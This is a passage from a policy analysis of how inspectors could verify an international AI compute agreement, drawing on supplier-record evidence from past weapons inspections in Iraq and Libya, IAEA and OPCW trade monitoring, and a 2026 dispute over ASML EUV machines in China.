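Only evidence from the data centre can show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, 30,000 H100s provide 65 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for nearly 99% of the chip-hours, and inspectors would have to check that the register was accurate.

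Inspectors could check declared jobs by rerunning a sample and comparing the results. The jobs may contain a company's most valuable code and data, so Scher and Thiergart want the repeat runs to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They also think it would be difficult to identify jobs from power consumption alone if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors.

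Limiting the connections between chips may be easier. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, whereas a model that answers users in text sends out relatively little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Inspectors would need physical access to the wiring but not to any code. A group of 128 H100s would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, so inspectors could also require occasional interruptions to stop a long run. But the group would pass 10²² in under three days, so the slow connections could not enforce the draft agreement's lower threshold.

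If none of these checks gives enough confidence, inspectors can have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable for chips in a monitored building.

All these checks depend on knowing how many chips there are. If an operator left 1,000 of its H100s off the inspectors' list, it would have about 2.2 million unrecorded chip-hours over the 90 days, three times what a 10²⁴ run requires. The job register could be accurate for every chip on the list and still miss that run. Inspectors would need to check the list against suppliers' serial numbers first.

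## What have supplier and export records shown in past weapons inspections?

International inspectors have checked governments' lists against suppliers' records, though for germs, missiles and centrifuges rather than chips. Their clearest success was in Iraq, where the records were for a nutrient that hospitals use to grow bacteria.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq denied ever having had a biological weapons programme and admitted only to basic research by ten people who had written ten papers.

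Hospitals use growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, to identify infections, but it can also be used to grow anthrax bacteria. In April 1995, UNSCOM (1995) reported that an Iraqi government purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said the agency had bought the medium for hospitals and ordered too much by mistake.

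The quantities made this very hard to believe. Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. It arrived in drums of 25–100 kg, whereas hospitals normally receive packages of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils soon after opening. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most. UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, so Iraq would have had to make the same mistake more than once.

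Iraq claimed it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in regions where rioters later destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork. It gave inspectors documents showing some of the deliveries, then admitted it had "recreated" the documents.

There are two accounts of how inspectors got the sales figures. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, drew on both bodies' work for its history, *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). According to that history, inspectors identified a supplier from original packaging found in Iraq, and the supplier told them which types of medium it had sold and how much. The news agency JTA, relaying a report in the *Times*, says that UNSCOM wrote to a handful of governments in December 1994, and that Israel provided copies of documents showing sales of 10 tons by a British company, Oxoid. Both accounts may be true, since 10 tons is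 only about a quarter of the 1988 imports. In both, the information came from a company's ordinary sales records, and inspectors had to look for it years after the sale.

In May and June 1995, inspectors asked Iraq to explain the evidence (UNMOVIC, 2003). On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive purposes but denied putting them into weapons. In August, General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days after he left Baghdad, Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). It later declared making at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax.

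The sales figures were probably a major reason for the July admission, but not the only one. Iraq also wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions, and its deputy prime minister had told UNSCOM in May that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if the prospects looked good. The figures were a smaller factor in the August admission, which followed the general's departure. They had shown that Iraq's account was false, but not what Iraq had made with the medium or where the weapons were.

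UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated the production and consumption figures in the declaration it drafted in July to account for the missing medium. Once a government knows what a supplier has disclosed, it can write a declaration to match. But UNMOVIC noticed that when Iraqi officials knew inspectors had talked to some suppliers, but not which ones or about what, they often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. An AI inspectorate might therefore learn more by asking for a declaration before revealing what Nvidia or TSMC had told it.

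Nobody fully accounted for Iraq's growth medium. UNSCOM (1999) said it still could not draw up a balance of Iraq's biological materials because neither side of the account had a firm basis. A former worker told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that about 550 kg of medium Iraq had declared "lost" had been used to make undeclared anthrax. The group also found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to develop its own growth medium, which foreign suppliers' records would not have shown.

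### Missiles, fermenters and reluctant suppliers

UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks that handled the payments. The number of participants made concealment difficult, because even if Iraq destroyed its copy of a contract, the seller, the shipper and the bank each had their own records.

A former supplier gave inspectors the quantity and serial numbers of the missiles it had sold to Iraq. UNMOVIC calls this information critical to working out whether any were missing. In chemical weapons inspections, suppliers' records helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of equipment that Iraq had not declared.

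But no supplier could have corrected one error in Iraq's account of its missiles. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when the true number was 83. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was making missile engines itself. A supplier's list of serial numbers covers only what that supplier sold, so it would also fail to reveal chips that a state made itself.

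Supplier records may also fail to show where equipment goes after it is sold, as with the fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria multiply, in Iraq's biological programme. In 1988, Iraq signed a contract for a 5,000-litre fermenter from abroad, but the supplier's government did not grant an export licence. Iraq instead moved nine smaller fermenters, with a combined capacity of about 14,000 litres, from its Veterinary Research Laboratories to the weapons plant. The original sellers' records could have accurately listed the veterinary laboratories as the customer. A government could likewise take AI chips from a university or a cloud company after the sale.

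Not all suppliers cooperated. UNMOVIC says governments' help varied, and it could not settle several important questions because former suppliers and their governments did not want to disclose how much they had assisted Iraq. Governments released their most sensitive information only after they were satisfied that inspectors could keep it confidential. Nearly eight years after inspections began, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraqi purchases. Yet these governments faced a Security Council mandate, and most had no continuing business with Iraq to protect, whereas a chipmaker would be reporting on some of its best customers.

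### Reporting every sale twice

In the growth-medium case, inspectors had to reconstruct sales that were several years old. The Security Council wanted later sales reported as they happened. Resolution 1051, of 27 March 1996, required UN members to tell inspectors about exports to Iraq that might be useful for weapons, and required Iraq to report its imports of all dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* summarises these duties. Inspectors would then have two independent reports of the same sale, and would have reason to investigate if one was missing.

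Inspectors could also check goods in person. UNSCOM had planned an office of export and import specialists in Baghdad to receive Iraq's forms. Its teams would tag goods at the declared user's site and could search for unreported goods anywhere in Iraq, including at the border.

UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import for weapons between 1996 and the inspectors' departure in 1998. UNMOVIC (2006) considered the system effective and said it gave "a high degree of confidence" that dual-use goods had not gone to forbidden activities. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a government would be foolish to put a machine in a weapons plant just after reporting it to inspectors.

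Inspectors found several cases in which the system had missed reportable foreign equipment obtained by Iraqi facilities because nobody had submitted a notification. Iraq said it had bought the equipment on the "local market", from private Iraqi traders who had imported it. The foreign seller may not have known that the equipment was for a government facility. Iraq used such traders frequently after the inspectors left.

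Supplier governments kept sending notifications between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in Iraq. Iraq stopped sending its own but kept preparing them, and handed over the backlog when inspections were about to resume. In those years it imported at least 380 missile engines through a state trading company, a local firm and a foreign one, all of which had good reason not to report them.

UNMOVIC concluded that export licensing alone had slowed Iraq but not stopped it, partly because licensing authorities had relied on certificates naming the end user without visiting the site. It recommended combining export controls by all potential suppliers, notifications of exports and imports, and on-site inspections. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that site visits also need to be thorough.

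### The Khan network

In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a firm that did engineering work for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Enrichment uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. Khan took centrifuge designs and knowledge of the parts suppliers back to Pakistan, and later built a network that sold the technology to other countries.

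Libya, one of the customers, announced in December 2003 that it was giving up a nuclear weapons programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent nearly five years checking its account of what it had bought. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) reports that Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200 in 1997. In 2000 it received two centrifuges of a more advanced model and ordered 5,000 more, then doubled the order to 10,000. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they included none of the rotating parts that a centrifuge needs to work.

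The network acted as a middleman for manufacturers and shippers in different countries rather than making most of this equipment itself. The IAEA lists thirteen of these countries, including Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and Malaysia. The records of the order were therefore scattered among many firms. A workshop that made one metal part would have known its shape and quantity but might easily not have known what it was for.

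After its announcement, Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments to the network. The agency compared Libya's account with payment and shipping documents, the equipment, traces of uranium on it, and interviews with Libyan scientists and members of the network. It judged Libya's account of the big order to be "consistent" with its findings. It called Libya's account of its centrifuge technology purchases as a whole only "not inconsistent", a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it.

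Information from the network's members also exposed an error in Libya's own account. Libya first told the IAEA that it had decided in 1995 to seek enrichment technology with Khan's help, but it revised this timeline after the members' information did not fit its explanations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. The IAEA now dates the first meeting with Khan to January 1984. Libya's first account was wrong by about a decade even though it was cooperating fully by then, which shows that inspectors need suppliers' records even when nobody is currently trying to deceive them.

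These records confirmed the history of Libya's nuclear programme but hadn't exposed it. The best-known discovery came in October 2003, when Italy seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. The Bush administration credited the seizure to Western intelligence. The search missed another container of advanced centrifuge parts on the same ship, according to IAEA officials cited by the Arms Control Association.

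Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981 but declared only 1,000, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. The mines' sales records should have included the other 1,263 tonnes, so a simple comparison with Libya's declaration might have raised questions long before Libya admitted the full amount in 2004.

Export controls failed to stop the network partly because it could choose where to operate. Tarvainen, who headed the IAEA unit that studies nuclear purchasing, explains in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that many states had poorly developed nuclear export controls and that free-trade zones might have minimal controls at best. States that refused exports shared the refusals within the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary arrangement with 45 members at the time, but did not regularly pass them to the IAEA. The agency had picked up weak signs of undeclared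 activity in Libya before 2003 but had not known whether they mattered.

### Asking companies about sales they refused

The IAEA set up Tarvainen's unit, the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit, in November 2004 to bring together what it knew about purchasing networks. The agency reasoned that a secret nuclear programme has to buy some sensitive goods on the open market, and that these purchases leave traces.

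In 2006 the unit began asking governments for information that companies would not normally report to anyone, including export licences that governments had denied and enquiries that companies had received but not fulfilled. By the end of 2007 the IAEA had contacted about 20 states, and several were already providing this information. Participation is voluntary, and the agency agreed to keep the information highly confidential.

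An enquiry that a supplier refused may show what a buyer is looking for before the buyer finds it, though it will not appear in a sales ledger. UNSCOM used this kind of evidence in Iraq. Iraq flatly denied trying to order anthrax strains known to be suitable for weapons, but the potential supplier confirmed the attempt. In the chip trade, a distributor that turned down a suspicious order for 2,000 servers could tell an inspectorate which company had asked and where it wanted them delivered. The inspectorate could then look for that company's name in the records of other suppliers, who might have been less careful.

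The voluntary arrangement was a fallback after the IAEA's staff proposed that its governing board ask all members for information on exports, refusals, purchase enquiries and commercial suppliers. Members would have been free to decline, but the committee that considered the proposal still could not agree on any recommendation. An AI inspectorate should therefore not assume that states would accept a requirement to provide similar information about chips.

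The unit's work has since become routine. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how an analyst compares a state's declarations with public trade statistics, including the UN's Comtrade database. The analyst checks quantities, dates, locations and the names of suppliers and recipients for inconsistencies. Analysts review trade in uranium and reactor parts regularly, and goods such as lasers and carbon fibre case by case. If something looks like an undeclared transfer, the IAEA can question the state or send inspectors.

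Trade analysts produced about 90 reports in 2017 for the groups that evaluate each state, according to *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018). It is hard to say how much the reports achieved. Neither Tarvainen nor Mead gives an example of a hidden programme that trade analysis discovered, although confidentiality could explain this. The safest conclusion is that the analysis helps the IAEA decide what to ask.

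### Export reports under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA also receives some export information that states are obliged to provide. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol to their agreements with the agency. Tarvainen says that under the protocol they must declare the manufacture of sensitive equipment and exports of specialised equipment and material, as well as nuclear material. The IAEA can also ask the importing state about its imports.

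Exporters report routinely, but importers report only when the IAEA asks. This reduces paperwork and lets the agency compare an export report with a later declaration by the importer. However, the agency will not notice a mismatch between the two unless it decides to check.

The reports also come from governments, not companies, and Tarvainen points out that a government may not know everything that happens on its territory. A government running a secret programme will leave it out. Tarvainen concludes that formal declarations lack the data needed to analyse smuggling networks, which is why the IAEA also wanted the voluntary information. If an AI inspectorate received TSMC's wafer counts only as a national total, it would not see the customers' names and could not recognise a case like Sophgo.

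### When two honest governments disagree

The largest effort to compare importers' and exporters' figures concerns chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their trade in listed chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals that have been or could be used for weapons but also have legitimate uses. Industry often produces Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

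Each year, both the exporting and the importing state declare how much of each chemical they traded with each other. The OPCW records a "transfer discrepancy" if the two amounts differ by more than a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kg and 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.

For trade in 2023, OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of 807 transfers above the threshold, or 70%. For 2022, OPCW (2024) found them in 592 of 835, or 71%. The share was also 71% for 2019, according to figures in the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). So importers and exporters have disagreed about most large shipments for years, at about the same rate.

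Very few of these disagreements are likely to involve weapons. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives a long list of innocent causes:

- In some countries "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes, and in others it means one thousand five hundred.
- A ship leaves in December and arrives in January. The exporter declares the cargo in one year and the importer in the next, which produces two discrepancies.
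- One state counts the total weight of a mixture and the other only the listed chemical in it.
- The exporter names a country through which the cargo merely passed.
- Goods go through a free port whose government does not know about them.

A single error in a declaration can produce several discrepancies. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture, while the importer declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The total amounts match, but comparing the declarations produces three discrepancies.

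Reporting thresholds can make two states' declarations disagree even when both states use the same threshold. Suppose each government requires a company to report its trade only if the total is a tonne or more. One company in the exporting country ships 1.2 tonnes and two others ship 0.7 tonnes each, all to the same importer. The exporting government declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing government declares 2.6, though everyone has followed national law. The draft AI agreement's exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents could have the same effect if governments applied it to each sale, because a distributor could sell thousands of chips in batches too small to report.

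In 2008, the OPCW's members agreed on what "import" and "export" mean, which the WTO says was intended to reduce mismatches. The exporter is now the country that dispatched the chemical, even if another country produced it. But OPCW (2024) guidance warns that customs offices, national laws and companies may use other definitions.

At this rate of error, a discrepancy is very weak evidence of diversion. Suppose one of the 807 large transfers involved a diversion. Inspectors who investigated only the discrepancies would still have to examine 567 of the 807. If better reporting cut innocent discrepancies to 5%, they would have to examine about 41. An AI inspectorate would therefore gain a great deal from settling definitions in advance, such as when a chip counts as exported.

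The records also arrive late. States declare each calendar year's chemical trade after the year has ended, so an inspector may not learn of a January shipment for a year or more. Only 76 of the 102 states that submitted their declarations for 2023 met the deadline. The OPCW then has to write to governments and wait for explanations, and a government may check its figures, find no mistake and stand by them.

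### Why chips would be harder, and in one way easier

Iraq's imports of growth medium stood out because legitimate demand was very small. In 1988 it imported almost 200 times what its hospitals used in a year, and 44% of that was missing. Demand for AI chips is very large, and 30,000 missing chips would be less than 3% of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China. Comparing missing chips with total imports reveals much more about a single buyer. Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained chips were 37% of its recorded imports, and inspectors could have asked the same sort of question about its data centres as they did about Iraq's hospitals.

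Chips are easier to track than chemicals or growth medium because they have serial numbers. Nobody can tell one kilogram of medium from another, and 30 tonnes of a chemical can go missing without exceeding the OPCW's threshold. A register of chips would be more like the missile supplier's list, and a misplaced comma would not matter. But there were relatively few missiles, and the inspectorate would have to track millions of chips through resales, repairs and replacements.

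Chips would also require much faster reporting. Iraq bought its growth medium in 1988 but did not admit to the weapons until 1995, four years after it said it had destroyed them. The evidence was still useful because the Security Council wanted to know what Iraq had done and to prevent it from restarting the program. A forbidden training run might take only 90 days, so annual declarations would arrive long after it had finished. Suppliers already record sales and deliveries as they occur, so weekly reports should be technically possible, but neither the nuclear nor the chemical system provides a model for them.

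Most chip sales are lawful, so sellers keep accurate invoices and have little to be ashamed of, unlike the firms that equipped Iraq's weapons programmes. The Khan network's middlemen hid their trade because it was almost entirely illicit. But a lawful sale gives an inspectorate no warning of later misuse, as with Iraq's veterinary fermenters.

Finally, Iraq and Libya were weak. Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions, and had bought about 95% of its chemical-weapon ingredients abroad. Inspectors could search its ministries and banks, and U-2 aircraft had flown 269 missions over the country for them by October 1995. When suppliers' figures contradicted Iraq's account, the Security Council could keep the sanctions in place until Iraq gave a better one. Libya had decided to cooperate before the IAEA began its investigation.

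The United States and China could refuse to answer. Both have a veto in the Security Council, would sit on the draft agreement's Executive Council, and have major chip companies under their jurisdiction. An inspectorate might obtain sales figures as damning as those for the growth medium and still be unable to make either government explain them. It could report the discrepancy to the other members, who would have to decide whether to keep restricting their own AI development without an explanation.

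## Are supplier records better evidence than US or Chinese intelligence?

The United States and China already have intelligence services that watch each other, and neither needs a treaty or a willing supplier to use them. Baker and colleagues expect these services to help check AI agreements through human sources, hacking and intercepted communications. They count it as an advantage that a state may be able to do this alone, but they also call the work adversarial, of unclear effectiveness and hard for third parties to verify. An inspectorate would be one of those third parties, so if a government gave it a tip to prompt a question or an inspection, it would have to decide how far to believe the tip.

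### The EUV accusation of June 2026

On 19 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's executives, over a series of meetings, that an EUV machine might be operating in China, where ASML has been unable to sell them since 2019. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, claimed to have indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but would not show any evidence because it was sensitive.

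Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine to China, or anything "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". ASML supported its denial with its inventory, which lists 340 working and retired machines, none of them in China.

According to Tom's Hardware, the officials' most specific claim was that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV, including systems for transporting the machines. A transport frame is used to move an EUV machine and isn't used inside one, so ASML's statement could be accurate even if such a frame had gone to China.

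Both sides could also have been honest about the machine itself. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. An American agency might have learned of this prototype running in a Chinese laboratory and assumed that ASML made it. Nobody has said publicly that this happened, but if it did, ASML's inventory and the agency's information would both be correct, and only the inference about who made the machine would be wrong.

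The Dutch government did little to clear the matter up. Trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) answered an MP's questions on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*. He wrote that the authorities act when they have grounds for enforcement, and that they currently had none. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence, though he agreed that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls. A week earlier, an internal note, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), had described the Bloomberg article as sharing "rumours". These statements favour ASML only slightly, because the Netherlands has an interest in the company's good name.

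No US agency appears to have published evidence since. In November, Stanciuc (2026) still stated as fact in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML had never shipped EUV machines to China.

### Who had a reason to mislead?

ASML's denial is very weak evidence on its own, because the company had so much to lose that it would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. In April, members of Congress had introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to the allies' equipment itself. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Proof that an EUV machine had reached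 China would have greatly helped the bill's supporters.

ASML's inventory of EUV machines is stronger evidence because outsiders could test it. ASML claims to know where every machine is, so an inspector could ask for each location and visit it.

The American officials had motives too. Techzine points out that Washington was pressing allies at the time not to renew export licences for DUV machines bound for China. Gore-Langton adds that US officials had aired suspicions about EUV machines in China before without producing evidence. An anonymous official who cites secret evidence also faces almost no consequences for being wrong. A single photograph of a machine with its serial number could have exposed a lie by ASML, so the company's account was probably more credible.

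A supplier can also mislead without lying. Nvidia now reports its revenue by where the end user is headquartered, not where the chips go, as Semafor's *US companies are still targets of China espionage, court developments show* notes. If a Chinese company's chips are in Malaysia, that revenue counts as Chinese, so an inspectorate that wanted to find the chips would need delivery addresses.

Suppliers also may not volunteer their suspicions. ASML (2025) told Dutch television that a supplier cannot judge whether a particular Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls, and that governments are responsible for national security. That is a reasonable position for a company, but it means an inspectorate would have to ask precise questions.

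### What an inspectorate could have asked

An inspectorate could have asked the American officials for details that don't identify an agent. It could have asked whether they suspected a complete machine or only parts, which province they thought the equipment was in, and since when. It could also have asked whether the source was a person, an image or a document, and whether any of the information originally came from ASML or one of its customers. A building's address might have been too revealing, but a province and a year would have given inspectors something to compare with ASML's records.

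From ASML, it could have requested:

- the serial number and address of each of the 314 working machines, with every interruption in its connection to ASML
- the disposal records of the 26 retired machines, and proof that the one SMIC bought is still in the Netherlands
- the location of every system ASML has built for transporting EUV machines
- a list of parts shipped to China that fit both EUV and DUV machines

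Inspectors would then have had to look at the machines. A small sample would not be enough, because if one of 340 machines were missing, a random check of 34 would have only a 10% chance of detecting it. Checking all of them is feasible, since many are in the same factories. Stickers can be moved, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, so inspectors should also watch each working machine print a wafer, which a replica could not do.

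If ASML accounted for all 340 machines, it would prove that none of its complete machines was in China. This would not rule out a Chinese-built machine or one assembled from parts, though Tom's Hardware considers assembly from spare parts impossible. To rule those out, inspectors would need to enter a building in China, and only American intelligence could tell them which one. An EUV machine is the size of a school bus, so nobody could remove it the night before a visit. China might refuse entry, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation.

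### Coverage and forgery

Only intelligence could find a site that no supplier had served. If China filled a tunnel with Huawei chips made on Chinese tools, no Western company would have an invoice, but an intercepted call or a disgruntled engineer might still reveal the tunnel. However, an intelligence service may have good sources in one province and none in the next, so the absence of a report means little. Supplier records have much more even coverage. For goods that a supplier sold and still services, such as EUV machines, a complete set of records with nothing amiss is real evidence that none are missing.

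Hao Global's lie to Lenovo shows that one false answer may spoil only a small part of a supplier's record. Hao Global's first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 circuit boards for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. Each board can hold eight Nvidia chips. The real buyer was in Shenzhen, and court documents show that the boards went from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. Lenovo had the correct quantity, price and pick-up details, but not the correct destination.

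Smugglers have other ways to deceive suppliers. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) reports that the same smuggling network allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, "Sandkyan". In another case, described in Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*, prosecutors say four people bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never did any real-estate business. Investigators can get evidence that no supplier holds, such as the messages between alleged smugglers in Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). But these were criminal investigations, whose evidence has to stand up in court, unlike a tip from an intelligence agency.

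A whole set of supplier records is harder to forge than one customer's statement, because a forger would also have to alter the copies that shippers, banks and customs offices keep. The state under suspicion can mislead intelligence agencies by staging activity for satellites or feeding an agent false documents. The government that shares intelligence can also leave out whatever weakens it, and an inspectorate that receives only a summary would not know.

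### Showing the evidence, and how soon

An inspectorate can audit ASML's service logs without endangering anyone, and ASML will keep collecting the same data afterwards. If the United States showed China a photograph from inside a Chinese factory, it might expose and lose the source who took it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make this problem worse because it requires everything to be shared with both governments, so any American tip about China would go to Beijing. The United States would presumably withhold its best information.

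Supplier records, like intelligence, are subject to secrecy. The Dutch government refused to tell parliament how many ASML machines were in Russia because a company's past exports are confidential, according to Tweede Kamer (2024). However, governments can change the laws and contracts that protect commercial secrets when they negotiate an agreement, but they can't remove the danger that disclosing intelligence can pose to an agent.

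Neither kind of evidence is reliably faster. ASML says it can detect an interruption in an EUV machine's connection as it happens, but a distributor's invoice might sit unread until someone asks for it. Even simple questions can take weeks when they go through a government. Sjoerdsma took 17 days to answer the MP, and his reply contained no figures about machines. An intelligence agency might hear of a secret data centre before the first chip arrives, earlier than any sales record could reveal it, but then wait months before telling anyone, to protect its source.

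### When two reports are really one

A supplier's record and an intelligence report are most useful together, provided they are independent. Suppose inspectors put the chance of a violation at a site at 5%, and a discrepancy in the service log is six times as likely if there is a violation as if there isn't. Finding a discrepancy then multiplies the odds of a violation by six, from 1:19 to 6:19, which raises the probability to 24%.

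The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites are in violation, and the log shows a discrepancy at 60% of those 50 and 10% of the 950 innocent sites. That flags 30 violators and 95 innocent sites, so 24% of the 125 flagged sites are in violation.

If an intelligence agency then reports on the 125 flagged sites with the same accuracy but from its own sources, it will flag 18 of the 30 violators and nine or ten of the 95 innocent sites. A site that both sources flag therefore has about a 65% chance of being a violator. But if the agency got its information from the same service log, it will flag all 125 sites, and however confident it sounds, the chance of a violation at each one will still be 24%.

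Inspectors often won't know which of these situations they are in. If they think the agency is as likely to have used the log as its own sources, the chance rises only to about 31%. Most of the benefit of a second report disappears unless someone can say where it came from.

In June 2026 the two sources disagreed. With the figures above, if intelligence reports a violation and an equally accurate log shows no discrepancy, the chance of a violation is about 12%, still more than twice the starting estimate. ASML should be much better at noticing a missing EUV machine than those figures assume. If its log would miss one only 5% of the time, the chance drops below 2%. This assumes that ASML reports its log honestly, which the physical check would test.

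American agencies may already have much of the data that an inspectorate would request from suppliers. *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Dassen, 2024) recounts that in November 2024 the House committee on China asked five technology companies for sensitive details of their exports. Less than a year later, the committee published its findings on the Chinese sales of ASML and four other toolmakers. Foundries report customer information to BIS, and Sjoerdsma confirms that the Netherlands regularly exchanges information about export controls with the United States. A US tip about a Chinese factory could therefore easily be based on ASML's shipping records.

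This kind of overlap may have occurred in Iraq. By one account, Israel's tip about the growth medium consisted of copies of a supplier's sales documents. If inspectors had then treated the supplier's confirmation as a second source, they would have counted the same sales twice.

Chinese intelligence on American facilities would have the same weaknesses. If Beijing told the inspectorate that a data centre in Texas held 20,000 undeclared chips, Washington would demand the evidence, and Beijing would be as reluctant to show it as Lutnick's officials were. Inspectors could compare the claim with the records of Nvidia and the server makers. A match would be unusually persuasive, because an American supplier has no reason to help China make a false accusation. But if the tip came from a customer list that Chinese hackers had stolen from Nvidia, the company's invoices would again not be independent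 confirmation.

### Substitute, cross-check or trigger

Supplier records could replace intelligence only where suppliers have nearly complete information, as ASML does about its own EUV machines. Elsewhere they would serve as a cross-check on a tip or as a reason to inspect. Their usefulness in these roles depends on what evidence the inspectorate requires before it visits a site. The table compares three rules for when to visit, applied to the same 1,000 sites. It assumes that the two sources are independent and that a visit always uncovers any violation.

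| Inspect a site when | Inspections | Violations found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources flag it | about 28 | 18 |
| Supplier records flag it | 125 | 30 |
| Either source flags it | about 223 | 42 |

If inspectors visit only when both sources flag a site, they avoid most of the wasted visits but find only 18 of the 50 violations. If they visit when either source does, they find more than twice as many, but about four in five visits find no violation, which governments probably would not accept. An inspectorate could instead send a written question whenever either source flags a site, and visit when both do or when the answer is unconvincing.

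Inspectors should probably be more willing to visit a site on the basis of supplier records alone than on an intelligence tip alone. They can show a government the invoice for 8,000 chips it has not declared and ask where the chips are. If a government faces only a secret accusation from its rival, it can call the accusation a pretext for spying, and other members would have no way to tell whether that was true.

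## Can firms disclose customer data and keep it confidential?

An invoice that proves a government has undeclared chips also shows the seller, the buyer and the price. To use such records, an inspectorate would have to get firms to hand over information that their customers gave them in confidence, and then keep it from anyone who could profit from it.

### What is secret, and from whom

| Information | Whose secret it is | Who could exploit it |
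|---|---|---|
| Order volumes | The customer's | Rival designers competing for the same factory capacity |
| Yield | The foundry's and the customer's | Rival foundries, and customers bargaining over wafer prices |
| Designs not yet on sale | The customer's | Rivals planning their own launches |
| Data-centre addresses | The operator's | Thieves, spies and military planners |
| Machine service logs | The toolmaker's and the factory's | Other toolmakers, and rival chipmakers estimating the factory's output |
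| Prices | The supplier's | Customers who pay more |

An inspectorate wouldn't need prices or unreleased designs to count chips, so firms could black those out. But it would need quantities and buyers, which customers guard closely. Waiting a year would make the data less sensitive, because a rival could learn little from old orders about a competitor's next product, but a forbidden training run might be over by then. Inspectors could also be tempted to trade on the data, because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are listed companies. Anyone who saw a big customer cancel its orders could trade before the news was public.

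### What the law forbids

Contracts are the first obstacle. Chipmakers promise their customers confidentiality, and a customer whose orders leak can sue or take its business elsewhere. These contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so a firm that volunteers a customer list takes more legal risk than one that is legally required to hand it over.

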